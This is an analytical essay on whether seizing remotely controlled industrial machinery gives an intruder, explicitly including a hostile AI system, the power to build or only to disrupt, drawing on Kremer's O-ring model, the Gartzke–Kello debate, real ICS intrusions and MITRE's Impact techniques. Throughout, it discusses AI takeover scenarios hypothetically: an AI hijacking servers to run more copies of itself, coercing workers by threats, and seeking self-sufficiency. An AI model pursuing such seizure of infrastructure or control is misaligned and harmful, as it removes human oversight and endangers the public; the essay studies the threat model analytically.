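# Remote control of machines as power to disrupt rather than to build

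## What it means to control a machine from a distance

Remote actuation means commanding physical devices over a network. These devices, called actuators, turn a signal into a physical effect, such as opening a valve, turning a motor, breaking a circuit or moving a robot arm. Utilities, railways, pipeline companies and manufacturers use remote actuation every day because it lets a few people in a control room run equipment across a factory or a whole region. An intruder could use the same connections to command that equipment. What the intruder could achieve, whether it is a criminal, a foreign state or a hostile AI system, depends on how the machinery works and on the work it requires from people on site.

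### The control loop

Engineers describe a controlled process, such as heating a house with a thermostat, as a loop of sensor, controller and actuator. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to the controller. The controller uses a control algorithm to calculate a correction from the reading and a target value, called the set point. It sends the correction to the actuator, which acts on the process. The sensor then measures the result and the cycle repeats, within milliseconds in some loops and minutes in others.

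This arrangement is a closed loop, because the output feeds back into the input. In an open loop, fixed settings govern the output and no measurement corrects it, as with a garden sprinkler on a timer. In manual mode, people do all the controlling. Loops can also be nested, so that the measurement in one determines the set point of another. In a power grid or a large plant, a supervisory computer sends set points to many local controllers and collects their readings. Some of the local devices can act without instructions from the centre. The computers, controllers and sensors together make up an industrial control system.

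A remote operator can change a machine's set points (such as the temperature a furnace should hold), change its sequence (the order and duration of its steps), or replace the program that links readings to actions. MITRE's *Impair Process Control* (2018), an entry in a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour, describes similar interference from the defender's side, listing altered parameters (such as the number of seconds a motor runs), unauthorised messages, and altered firmware, the low-level software inside a device. The messages can be false readings as well as false commands, and a false reading may lead staff to do the wrong thing themselves.

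None of these changes alters the hardware. Car assembly lines often run on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers whose memory the user can rewrite. According to NIST, such systems generally have no central control server and need little human involvement. Someone with access could give a controller entirely new instructions, but those instructions would still act through the same motors and welding guns.

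Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites commonly have a further limit, the safety instrumented system. When the process crosses a preset threshold, the system's sensors, logic and actuators bring it to a safe state, often by shutting it down. The system is often independent of the ordinary controls, although some newer designs let the two communicate. When it works, it reduces the harm a bad command can do.

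### Four uses of one plant

Whoever seizes a machine can disrupt it, keep it running, redirect it to another output, or build new capacity with it. A car-body welding line, such as the new one at BMW's Munich plant, shows how much these differ. According to a press file from BMW Group (2026), the plant's body shop has about 800 robots, makes roughly 3,800 spot welds in each body, and is about 98 per cent automated. To make a spot weld, a robot brings electrodes to the metal sheets, and a current of several thousand amperes melts the metal into a small nugget that joins the sheets, as *Literal-Aware Knowledge Graph Embedding for Welding Quality Monitoring* (2023) explains in a case from the German engineering company Bosch.

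One stop command is enough to disrupt the line. It halts the robots, and because bodies move from station to station, a halt at one station soon holds up the others. Intruders have stopped real plants, and stopping one requires no deliveries or cooperation from anyone. An intruder can also disrupt the line by misdirecting or damaging it. Wrong settings produce defective bodies, though MITRE observes that such changes are often noticeable in the product. The disruption may not last long, since the staff can isolate the controllers and restart the line.

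Keeping the line running takes steel, power and repair. An underground transport system carries pressed parts from the press shop to the body shop. The press shop depends on deliveries of cut steel and aluminium sheet. It works three shifts a day from Monday to Saturday and keeps Sunday for preventive maintenance. The robots and welding guns need electricity and liquid cooling.

The electrodes also wear. *An Adaptive Multivariate Functional Control Chart* (2025), a statistical study with a case from car-body welding, describes how wear degrades the welds.

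Plants dress the electrodes at intervals to counteract wear, and eventually renew them. *An Adaptive Multivariate Functional Control Chart* compares 708 welds made just after a renewal with 552 made just before one, to see whether a weld's electrical resistance can reveal the wear early. Dressing may be automatic, but new electrodes have to come from outside.

Some maintenance can be done over a network, and NIST describes remote diagnostics and repairs at unstaffed or distant sites as common. A technician can reload a controller's software remotely, but someone has to be on site to replace a leaking coolant hose. The 98 per cent figure should be read with that in mind, since it describes one shop in normal production, where BMW still has employees on the machinery. They no longer have to keep pace with the line and can take on supervision. Automated systems carry out about 60 per cent of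 the transport tasks in the plant's logistics, and forklifts still move the containers that arrive by truck.

Redirecting the line can be easy or very hard, depending on how much the new product differs from the old one. The Munich line already handles several body variants, so switching among them may need only commands. A remote party could write the new programs that a different product needs, but it could not transmit the new fixtures, the frames and clamps that hold parts in position. *Reconfigurable Inspection in Manufacturing* (2023), a review of adaptable production equipment, describes custom fixtures for cutting and welding, and the adaptable assembly lines it covers make variants within one family of parts. The press shop has the same limit. Each pressing step uses its own tool, which can weigh up to 45 tonnes. BMW can change tools in three minutes, but only if toolmakers have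 already made the new one.

Building a second line takes construction, suppliers and crews. BMW's project shows how much work is involved when the owner and the authorities support it and the money is available. To make room, the company moved engine production from Munich to Britain and Austria. It then reorganised about a third of the site in 18 months (BMW Group, 2026, *Ready for the Neue Klasse*). Technicians ran the equipment without cars on the line, employees trained for the new model, and the plant built trial cars before any for sale. Series production began in August 2026 (Padeanu, 2026, *2027 BMW i3 Hits The Assembly Line As Series Production Begins*). According to Fakti.bg's *BMW i3 customer deliveries begin*, the whole modernisation took four years and cost about €650 million, which covered four buildings, including the body shop.

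For comparison, BMW received building rights for a battery factory on a new site at Irlbach-Straßkirchen, in Lower Bavaria, in April 2024. It began installing equipment in June 2025, made the first test batteries at the end of that year, and scheduled series production for October 2026. BMW describes this two-and-a-half-year timeline as a record pace. The factory has since opened and cost around €1 billion, according to BMW Group's *Series production gets underway*. It will employ up to 1,600 people and assembles batteries from cells that other manufacturers make.

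These figures come mostly from a company advertising its own efficiency, and a car plant is a demanding example. A small workshop would take less time and money. Even so, BMW planned the Munich body shop in simulation before building it. Planning is the part of the job that software does best, and the rest still took contractors, equipment makers and trained staff.

### Repertoire

A machine's repertoire is the set of things it can do by command alone, without new tools, materials or hands. A water pump is a special-purpose machine with a short repertoire: start, stop, speed up and slow down. Those few commands can matter a great deal to a town that depends on the pump, but no command will make it filter the water or weld a pipe.

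A computer is a general-purpose machine. A server that handles payroll in the morning can run weather forecasts in the afternoon without anyone visiting it. An intruder who takes control of a computer can do nearly everything its owner could, and many things the owner never tried. Common intuitions about hacking come from computers, and they apply poorly to a pump. They also overstate what a computer can do, because it outputs only signals and cannot, for example, replace its own failed power supply.

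Industrial robots fall somewhere in between. An arm looks general because it can follow many paths within its reach, but it carries a particular tool and stands in a particular place. *Evolution of flexible industrial assembly* (2022) describes conventional heavy robots as the backbone of much industrial automation, but also as immobile and difficult to reconfigure. It calls them impractical for assembly, which accounted for 7.3 per cent of robot sales according to a 2015 figure it cites. That figure is old, and it is weaker evidence of what robots could do than of what companies bought.

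A machine's repertoire also depends on its surroundings. A press with a crane and a rack of twenty tools can do more by remote command than the same press with one tool. Connected machines may therefore have a wider repertoire together than separately, and much of the disagreement about seized machinery is about how much wider.

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, has a related principle called requisite variety: a system must have enough capacity to counter whatever its environment does to it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a heater too weak for a blizzard, which cannot hold the room at the chosen temperature however good the thermostat is. The paper distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do as configured. This distinction also applies to a seized machine. If the owner has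 set a heater never to run at full power, an intruder can remove that limit, but getting more heat than full power provides would take a bigger heater.

### Takeover and sustained production

Takeover means that an AI system, or a group of them, gains lasting control that people cannot reverse. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they note that AI disruption alone can cause people to lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, a long blackout could leave a government unable to carry out its plans, but it would count as a takeover only if it left some AI system with a lasting ability to pursue its own goals.

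Sustained production means making and replacing power, chips, machines and parts for years. AI systems depend on it because they run on chips in data centres, which need electricity and cooling, and all of that equipment eventually fails. Existing stocks might carry an AI system through the first weeks or months after a takeover, but not through a decade. A scenario that ends with an AI in charge therefore needs an account of who makes the power, chips and parts afterwards. That account has to include either why people would go on making them, or where the machines that make them came from and who repairs those machines. The strictest version of this requirement is what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and infrastructure that could keep growing in number if every human died.

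The main positions on the question are these:

- Control of existing machines gives an intruder the power to stop, misdirect or damage them, and very little power to build.
- Disruption is enough to take power, because societies that depend on the machines would have to give way.
- People would do the building, whether for pay, under threat, through deception or out of conviction.
- Flexible factories, whose machines make different parts from different files, would let commands alone produce new equipment.
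- Automated laboratories would give an AI system the means to run experiments and develop new technology without hands of its own.
- General-purpose robots would supply the hands, and could in time build and repair the machines that production needs.

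## The argument that control of machines gives power to stop, not to build

The claim that seized machinery gives an intruder power to disrupt, and very little power to build, is the one that all the other positions answer. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. Production needs every necessary step to work, while disruption needs only one step to fail.
2. Most machines have a narrow repertoire, so commands alone cannot turn them to new products.
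3. Materials, tooling and repair reach the machines through people.
4. Steering a process to a useful new state takes more knowledge of the process than upsetting it does.

If all four hold, a party that commands many machines but has nobody on site can stop much of what they do, keep some of it going for a while, and build almost nothing. The conclusion covers only what commands can achieve by themselves, so it does not apply to an intruder with a workforce or with robots that can do a workforce's jobs. Because the claim is about degree, one hijacked machine that made something useful would not refute it, but a supply chain that ran for years without human help would.

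### Every step or any step

In a well-known model by the economist Michael Kremer, production is a series of tasks, and a mistake in any one can ruin the product (*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, 1993). Kremer named the model after the O-ring seals on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because a cold launch made those seals malfunction.

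Kremer writes expected output as:

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here n is the number of tasks, k is capital, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when workers perform every task perfectly. Each q is a worker's skill at one task, which Kremer defines as the share of its maximum value that the product keeps, on average, when that worker does the task.

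The skill levels in each task (the q's) are multiplied together, so one task done badly reduces the value of all those done well. Kremer gives the example of an economy in which skill halves in two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75 per cent, since a half times a half is a quarter, even though everyone else works as well as before.

Kremer developed his model to explain wages and the income gap between rich and poor countries, but it is easy to adapt to intruders who control machines remotely. Let q be the chance that a step is fully commandable, meaning that a remote party can get it done repeatedly with nobody on site. If a product takes 40 necessary steps, q is 95 per cent for each, and the steps are independent, the chance that the whole chain is commandable is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent.

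Stopping any one step stops the whole chain. Even if the remote party had just a 10 per cent chance of stopping any given step, its chance of stopping at least one of the 40 would be 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5 per cent. With a 95 per cent chance at each step, it would be almost certain to stop at least one.

The 95 per cent figure is an illustrative assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. At 99 per cent a step, the chance that the whole 40-step chain can be commanded is about 67 per cent. For a 400-step chain, it is below 2 per cent, so long chains need steps that are nearly perfect.

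The same multiplication applies to the plant's owner, who still produces goods because employees notice and fix failed steps, which keeps each q close to 1. An intruder who takes over the controls does not gain the help of those employees.

### Testing the multiplication

Kremer assumes that workers' mistakes are independent, but the steps in a factory often are not. Several stations may use the same type of controller, so a party that can command one can probably command the rest. In the extreme case, where either all 40 steps can be commanded or none can, the chance of commanding the whole chain is 95 per cent, not 13 per cent. Real plants presumably fall in between, and the worked example overstates the difficulty for any plant whose steps share controls.

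For other plants the calculation understates the difficulty. A step that must be done by hand has a q of zero, which makes the whole product zero. The welding robots in Munich, for example, cannot fetch their own new electrodes. This may not matter for a few days, while the old electrodes still work, but it does over a year.

The number of steps also depends partly on how a job is divided. Kremer points out that a waiter's job could count as one task with a q of 0.97, or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the payment) with a q of about 0.99 each. Dividing the job this way does not make it riskier. Likewise, if the same 40 production steps are counted as 80, the 95 per cent figure for each step has to rise, and remote production is no less likely to succeed. The risk depends on the number of separate ways in which command can fall short, and no one has counted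 these for most plants.

Failure can also be partial. In Kremer's definition, a q of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins one item in twenty, or one who always leaves the item with 95 per cent of its value. On the second reading, the 40-step chain always delivers something, worth about 13 per cent of the perfect product. A badly finished shelf bracket will still hold up a shelf, though a computer chip with one bad layer may be scrap.

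Workarounds matter more than any of this. In Kremer's model, quantity cannot replace quality within a single chain, so two mediocre chefs cannot stand in for one good chef. But he notes that the analysis changes when one worker backs up another, as a second pilot does. Firms in the model can also copy the whole process as often as they like, and such copies help an intruder looking for a working plant. The table shows how much they help, using the 13 per cent plant from the worked example and assuming that plants are independent.

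| Arrangement | Chance that commands alone are enough |
|---|---|
| One plant with 40 steps | 13% |
| Any one of 20 interchangeable plants | 94% |
| 20 different plants, all of them necessary | about 1.5 in a billion billion |
| 20 necessary stages, each with 20 interchangeable plants | 27% |
| The same 20 stages, but one of them has only a single plant | 4% |

The argument is weak for a single product that many plants make, because somebody who wants one batch needs only the most automated plant. The argument is strong for a supply chain, where the mine, the refinery, the chemical works and the machine-tool maker all have to deliver and none can replace another.

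The last two rows show, however, that spare plants at every stage help a great deal. With 40 plants a stage instead of 20, the chance rises from 27 to 92 per cent. A long chain can still work, but it becomes hopeless when some stages have only one or two plants, because spare capacity at other stages cannot make up for them.

The 94 per cent is probably too high. Plants that make the same thing tend to make it in the same way, and if all 20 need a person to load the parts, 20 plants are no better than one.

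Advocates of the argument can easily overlook that interchangeable plants also make disruption harder. If 20 plants make a product, an intruder has to stop all of them to deprive a country of it. If the chance of stopping each plant is 98.5 per cent, the chance of stopping all 20 is about 74 per cent, and the owners will begin restarting them at once. Stopping is still much easier than building, but the gap is narrower for common goods made by many plants than for a product made by only one.

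Firms that cannot rely on outside suppliers often bring the work in-house. McDonald's could not buy beef of the right quality in Russia and was not allowed to import it, so it arranged its own beef production. According to Kremer, firms that do this become prone to a breakdown anywhere along a longer chain. An AI system trying to do without people would be in the same position with every input, from ore onwards, and each step it took over would add another q to the multiplication.

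Kremer supports the model with broad patterns, such as that rich countries tend to specialise in complicated products like aircraft while poor ones make textiles. He says that each pattern could have several causes. The patterns are reasonable evidence that multiplication matters in real economies, but they do not give values for the q's of a seized factory.

### Narrow machines and human deliveries

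A seized machine that can do only a few things can still be useful to an intruder who wants its existing output. An AI system that took over a power station, for example, would presumably want electricity, which the station already makes.

The limits appear when something wears out or the need changes. A power station cannot make its own replacement turbine blades, and the factory that makes the blades cannot make the furnaces it uses to cast them. Each narrow machine depends on the output of others, so the premise about repertoire strengthens the premise about steps. The less each machine can do, the more plants a self-sustaining system needs and the longer the chain becomes. A machine that could make many different parts would shorten the chain, so flexible factories are a serious reply to the argument.

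Plants depend on people because of how their owners have set them up. Owners use people for irregular jobs such as unloading a lorry, finding a leak or replacing a worn part, often because people do them more cheaply or reliably than machines. Nothing in physics requires this, and owners could automate more of these jobs. But an intruder who takes control of the machines in an existing plant would still need people for the jobs that haven't been automated, such as opening the door at the loading dock.

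The argument probably depends on this premise more than on the other three. If machines could fetch their own materials and repair one another, production would still need every step, but a failed step could be fixed on the spot, much as it is in the owner's plant today. The multiplication would still apply, but it would matter much less.

The premise that materials and repairs come through people also does not establish that those people would refuse to work for an intruder. Drivers and mechanics might well carry on for pay, or without knowing who had placed the order. The intruder would then have a workforce, and the argument would show only that the intruder needs one.

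Existing stocks may keep quite a lot going for a week, so the argument gets stronger with every month that production has to continue.

### What an intruder has to know

An intruder can gain access to a plant's controls without understanding how the plant works. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017), in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, coined the term "process comprehension" for an understanding of everything, physical and computational, that lets a system safely deliver a service such as water treatment. (ICS stands for industrial control system.) Using a small test installation with equipment typical of real utilities, they examined what an intruder would have to learn to make a process do a chosen thing without the operators noticing.

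Green and colleagues concluded that an intruder without detailed knowledge of a plant is unlikely to achieve more than obvious disruption, which staff would detect immediately. No single source contains all the knowledge needed to do more, and people often acquire it through hands-on work in real plants. Two water works may do the same job, but they differ in scale, equipment and configuration, so Green and colleagues expect an intruder to have to learn how each one's process works.

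Krotofil had drawn a similar distinction in *Rocking the pocket book*, a 2015 paper for the Black Hat security conference, writing that "breaking into a system is not the same as breaking a system". Causing a chosen physical effect requires knowledge outside computer security, including how the process is controlled and under what conditions it fails. Speakers at the TROOPERS security conference in 2019 said that damage with a strategic and lasting effect will be specific to one process and will require a good understanding of it.

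This research concerns damage and doesn't measure how hard it is to produce something. It directly supports the claims that crudely stopping a machine takes little knowledge and that causing chosen or lasting damage takes a lot. The premise about useful new states is an inference that goes beyond this evidence, but it seems sound. For example, most combinations of oven temperature and baking time leave a loaf raw or burnt, and only a few give bread. A baker who switches to a new recipe has to find those few again, while someone who only wants to spoil the loaf can use almost any setting.

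A plant in normal operation is an exception, however, because the owner's programs already keep it in a useful state. An intruder who leaves those programs alone needs to know almost nothing to keep the plant running, at least until a fault occurs that the programs cannot handle. Lack of knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle to redirecting a plant but only a minor one to keeping it running.

Green and colleagues were also thinking of people, mostly those with few resources, such as activists who rely on public tools. Much of the knowledge is in drawings, manuals and configuration files. An AI system that obtained these could read them far faster than a person, and for many plants at once. Some of the rest is tacit knowledge that workers have never fully written down, which is a particular concern in chip-making. Better AI systems would probably weaken this premise the most of the four,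 since they are best at acquiring knowledge. But a system that identified exactly which bearing had failed would still need a way to get a new one to the plant.

### Gartzke on conquest and coercion

A version of the argument appeared earlier in security studies. In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2013) responded to American officials' warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". He thought the officials had shown how much harm an attack over the internet could do, but had not explained what a state would gain from one. He argued that cyberwar by itself cannot achieve conquest or, in most cases, coercion.

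He uses "conquest" to mean capturing and controlling the people or resources in a place, and "coercion" to mean harming an enemy, or threatening to, so that it does something it would not otherwise do. He gives separate reasons for each.

Disrupting a country's machines is not enough to conquer it, because the damage is temporary. Cutting off power or closing airports could do great harm, but Gartzke expects crews to fix most such damage quickly and fairly cheaply. The attacker has to exploit the enemy's weakness while it lasts. Gartzke compares such attacks to the artillery barrages of the First World War, which cleared enemy trenches but achieved a breakthrough only if infantry followed.

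He also reworks the Pearl Harbor comparison by supposing that the Japanese aircraft of 1941 had carried bombs that disabled ships for hours, days or perhaps weeks but did no permanent harm. The raid would still have brought the United States into the war, and the fleet would soon have been ready to fight. Japan's planners, he argues, would almost certainly have preferred not to start such a war. The real raid was meant to gain time for Japanese ships and soldiers to capture oilfields in Southeast Asia.

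The case against coercion is that a credible threat helps the target defend itself. A target has good reason to suspect a bluff, so the attacker has to prove that it can do the damage. In doing so, the attacker reveals where the target is weak, and the target can then repair the weakness or work around it. Gartzke calls capabilities that are lost this way "use and lose" and contrasts them with stealth aircraft. The United States could reveal its stealth aircraft in the 1990s without making them much less effective, because other countries were slow to find countermeasures.

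Anonymity makes it even harder for the attacker to coerce a government. The government cannot give in to an attacker it cannot identify, and it may doubt that whoever sends the demand is behind the attack. Even if the government complies once, the attacker will struggle to show that it could strike again.

Gartzke concludes that cyberattacks mainly help states that are already strong, because those states have the forces to follow up on them. When Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, it sent tanks as well as hackers, and he judges that the tanks did more to make Georgia insecure.

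Much of this also applies to an AI system that has seized control of machinery. Cutting off a country's electricity would give the system an opportunity, but it could do little with that opportunity without soldiers, workers or robots. By this reasoning, the system would be in a weaker position than the weak states Gartzke had in mind, which at least have some people to act for them.

Two of Gartzke's assumptions are less secure in the AI case. Quick repair depends on the attack ending and on repair crews being able to work and communicate. An attacker that kept hitting many systems at once for months could make recovery much slower. "Use and lose" also depends on the attacker having few capabilities to use up. Gartzke acknowledges that nations with capable militaries are better able to "reveal and replace", exposing one exploitable weakness while holding others in reserve. An AI system that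 found weaknesses faster than defenders could close them would have the same advantage. The article also rests mostly on reasoning, with a handful of cases, and it dates from 2013.

Both objections concern coercion, and neither shows that control of machines gives an attacker the means to build. But if coercion worked well enough, an AI system might obtain its workforce by threats. Gartzke's reasoning cannot settle whether people give in to such threats, which requires evidence about extortion and forced labour.

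### The exchange with Kello

*International Security* published an opposing article by Lucas Kello in the same issue as Gartzke's. Kello argued that cyberweapons were widening the range of possible harms between war and peace, and that scholars who looked only for war in the traditional sense would miss the danger. A year later, Jon Lindsay and Kello debated the question in letters published as *A Cyber Disagreement*. Lindsay was working with Gartzke on a related project and had read drafts of his article, but Gartzke did not take part in the exchange.

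Lindsay objected that if attacking were as easy as Kello believed, there should have been more major attacks. As of 2014 he knew of only one that had damaged physical infrastructure, the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment. States with large intelligence agencies had spent years planning it. It also needed secrecy to work, which he argued limited how much damage its planners could attempt. Against Kello, he argued that because cyberattacks are of so little use for conquest or coercion, people use them for lesser things such as espionage, piracy and protest.

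In reply, Kello listed harms that had already happened. Attackers had disrupted Estonia's banks and government services, paralysed Georgia's central bank, destroyed hundreds of Iranian centrifuges, and disabled tens of thousands of computers at the world's largest oil company. He thought the absence of worse attacks proved little, since fear of retaliation might explain it, just as it might explain why nobody had used nuclear weapons recently.

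That comparison has some force, but it is not enough on its own. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki demonstrated the destructive power of nuclear weapons, whereas the two men disagreed about the worst a cyberattack could do. Restraint is also a weaker explanation when the attacker has no territory or population to lose, as might be true of an AI system.

Kello then granted, for the sake of argument, that computer code is an ineffective tool of coercion. He worried mainly that groups other than states can now do alarming harm and push a crisis beyond governments' control, and that states can blunder into conflict when one mistakes spying for the start of an attack. He expected the greatest change in who can cause a crisis, and less change in the balance of power between states.

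Kello's reply does not dispute the claim about building, since he never suggested that attackers could make or hold anything by computer alone. He disagrees with Gartzke and Lindsay about how much disruption matters. His point there about actors other than states is the more relevant one for AI, because it does not require the attacker to win anything or even to make a credible demand. During the 2007 attacks, Estonian officials considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause, which could have drawn the alliance into a confrontation with Russia.

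## What hijacked machines have been made to do

Since Lindsay and Kello's exchange in 2014, intruders have cut off electricity in Ukraine and stopped turbines, pumps and a generator in other countries. These cases show what intruders have done with the machinery they seized.

### Six intrusions

Lindsay and Kello had already discussed Stuxnet, the oldest of the six. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) gives the size and duration of the two Ukrainian blackouts. *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, covers an attack on a plant that produces heat and electricity. CBS News gathered accounts from the affected towns in *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*.

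The British case is the least certain of the six. Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* repeats a report in The Telegraph. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, said the government had taken the incident seriously but, according to The Jerusalem Post, did not say who was responsible or when and where it happened.

| Case | Use achieved | Size | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
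| Stuxnet, Iran | Disrupt (damage) | Hundreds of centrifuges destroyed | Permanent for those machines | Kello |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Disrupt (stop) | 230,000 people without power | 6 hours | Maschmeyer |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Disrupt (stop) | 202.9 megawatts, enough for about 600,000 Ukrainian households | 75 minutes | Maschmeyer |
| Poland, December 2025 | Disrupt (stop) | A steam turbine and a water treatment system, at a plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people | A short outage, with no loss of heat to homes | CERT Polska |
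| Minnesota, July 2026 | Disrupt (stop) | More than 30 water systems affected, including a plant in the town of Braham | About 90 minutes to restart the Braham plant | CBS News |
| Britain, July 2026 | Disrupt (stop) | One small generator | Four days, according to newspapers | Ynet |

All six are cases of disruption. No intruder is known to have kept a plant running for their own purposes, switched it to making another product or built anything with it.

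Most of the stoppages were also short, largely because of the staff. In Ukraine, employees switched to manual control both times. Public works employees in South St. Paul, Minnesota, did the same, and the water never stopped. Braham's water tower holds about two days' supply, which gave workers time to restore a backup. Staff took four days to restore the British generator, but a government source told The Telegraph that the site was "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's capacity.

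The Minnesota row probably understates the worst of what happened in the United States that month. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a federal alert about lost water pressure and flooding after attacks on water systems in at least seven states. Some authorities told residents to boil their water. But Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, said in PBS News' *What we know about the cyberattacks on water systems in 7 states* that very few of the cases involved disruptive actions.

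Six cases are a small sample. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) counts 163 incidents that victims confirmed in a single quarter, though Kaspersky sells security products. Such counts are also bad at detecting one of the four uses, keeping a plant running exactly as before, because the victim would have no incident to report. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), for example, describes intruders who spent a long time inside the network of a large Polish heat and power plant before they tried to sabotage it. The plant supplied heat to almost half a million customers throughout.

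The owner's staff and programs were running that plant, so it hardly counts as hijacked production. The same report includes a similar example from more than 30 wind and solar sites, which kept generating electricity after attackers cut them off from the grid company's remote control. Redirecting a plant would be much harder to hide than leaving it running, since somebody would eventually notice the missing steel or the unfamiliar product.

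### MITRE's two lists

MITRE's catalogue of attacks on industrial control systems draws on more experience than six cases can offer. It groups intruders' techniques by purpose, and one group, called Impact, contains the effects on the plant and its owner. It has 12 entries:

- loss of availability, control, view, protection, safety, and productivity and revenue
- denial of control and denial of view
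- manipulation of control and manipulation of view
- damage to property
- theft of operational information

"View" means what the operators can see of the process. A denial of view ends when the interference does, whereas a loss of view lasts until someone goes to the equipment and restarts it or operates it by hand.

Manipulation of control comes closest to redirecting a machine. It includes changing set points and can continue for a long time if operators do not notice. MITRE also mentions processes that appear to work normally but that intruders have altered to serve their own goals. That description could cover an intruder who gets something useful out of a running plant, but none of the 12 techniques consists of making goods. MITRE's overview of June 2026 still listed 12 techniques.

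The list may contain only harms because MITRE defines Impact as an attempt to "manipulate, interrupt, or destroy" the victim's systems. The separate catalogue for ordinary computers helps test this explanation, because it defines Impact in almost the same words. An older edition, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces, has 14 techniques. Twelve destroy, alter or block something, for example by wiping disks or shutting systems down. The other two are Financial Theft and Resource Hijacking, in which the victim's machines work for the intruder.

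The definition therefore did not exclude productive uses from the list for computers, and it is probably not why the industrial list has none.

### Why computers are the exception

The usual example of resource hijacking is illicit cryptocurrency mining. Some cryptocurrencies pay whoever first finds a number that solves a puzzle, and computers search for it by trying one number after another. An intruder who runs this search on other people's computers collects the payments, and the owners pay for the electricity.

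Hijacked computers suit cryptocurrency mining because they are general-purpose machines that can already do everything it requires. Mining uses electricity but no new materials, so nobody has to order or unload anything. The result is a number, which the computer sends out over the same network that brought the command.

Mining also avoids the multiplication in Kremer's model, because each computer searches by itself and the contributions add up. If an intruder controls 10,000 similar computers and the owners recover 1,000 of them, the other 9,000 still do 90 per cent of the work. A production chain with 40 necessary steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of working, has about a 1.5 per cent chance of working as a whole. Some computing is harder than mining to split among separate machines. Training a large AI model, for instance, usually takes many chips that exchange results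 constantly, so scattered office computers are poorly suited to it.

The exception matters more for an AI system than for a criminal, because the AI system itself runs on computers. Hijacked servers could let it run more copies of itself without a factory or a workforce. But it would depend on the owners to supply power and cooling and to replace failed parts, and hijacking servers would not give it a way to make new ones.

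For a physical machine to be as useful to a hijacker, it would have to meet several conditions:

- The product that the intruder wants is within the machine's repertoire.
- The machine needs no materials, or they keep arriving without the intruder's help.
- The product reaches the intruder without anyone carrying it.
- Someone continues to maintain the machine, either unaware of the new use or willing to tolerate it.

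A wind turbine meets some of these conditions. The wind is free and the electricity leaves by cable, but the turbine can make only electricity, and the intruder needs equipment at the other end to use it. A security camera comes closer to meeting them, since its product is information. A 3D printer can make many different things, but it runs out of plastic, and in an ordinary workshop the finished part stays on the printer until someone removes it. The Munich press shop falls much further short of the conditions, because it relies on deliveries of sheet metal and on tools that weigh 45 tonnes.

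### Maschmeyer's trilemma

Maschmeyer explains the modest results of cyberattacks differently, by the intruder's position rather than the type of machine. He regards hacking as a form of subversion, in which the intruder secretly exploits weaknesses in someone else's system to turn it against its owner. Subversion takes fewer resources and carries less risk than force, but it takes effort to stay hidden and to work through equipment that other people designed.

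He argues that this effort limits an operation's speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon after its start the operation produces effects. Intensity combines the severity of the effect on each target with the number of targets. Control is how far the intruder commands the system and the effects that follow. Improving any one of these tends to worsen the other two, which is why he calls the problem a trilemma. An intruder in a hurry has less time to study the target, and so tends to achieve less and to control it less well. More severe effects need longer preparation, during which the owner may discover the intrusion, and they are more likely to have unintended consequences.

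Maschmeyer tested the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine. He interviewed 23 people there in 2018 and used forensic reports and leaked documents. He chose Ukraine because the trade-offs should have been mild there. Russia is a leading cyber power, many Ukrainian plants used Russian technology, and the group behind four of the operations had years to improve. NotPetya and BadRabbit, in the table, are malicious computer programs.

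| Operation | Preparation | Number of targets | Severity | Outcome | Strategic value to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Low | High | Service back within 20 hours | Negligible |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | High | High | Power back within 6 hours | Negligible |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | High | Highest | Power back within 75 minutes | Negligible |
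| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Highest | Medium | Data destroyed, with collateral damage | Significant |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Low | Low | Spread stayed under control | Negligible |

The grid attacks suggest that causing a chosen physical effect takes a lot of knowledge. Before the 2015 blackout, the intruders spent 14 months learning to operate the equipment they had reached. The outage affected less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's population and about 0.015 per cent of its electricity use that day.

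The attackers spent another year on a more advanced tool for the 2016 attack. In theory it could have done lasting damage, but they made a basic error in its commands and it did none. The grid company restored power faster because it had learned from the previous year, which broadly fits Gartzke's idea of "use and lose".

NotPetya was the only one of the five that mattered strategically. It had a measurable effect on Ukraine's national output by destroying data on ordinary computers, without commanding any breakers or valves. Maschmeyer attributes its enormous reach to its makers losing control of it, since it spread well beyond what they seem to have intended. This fits the trilemma, but it also shows that an attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage can act quickly and on a very large scale.

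Five operations are few for a theory about how three variables move together, and the ratings of "high" and "low" involve judgement. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Jason Healey (2022) accepts the trade-offs but doubts that they keep cyberattacks as weak as Maschmeyer thinks. Healey had made an observation similar to Maschmeyer's in 2013, when he wrote that the effects of attacks so far had been "either widespread but fleeting, or persistent but narrowly focused".

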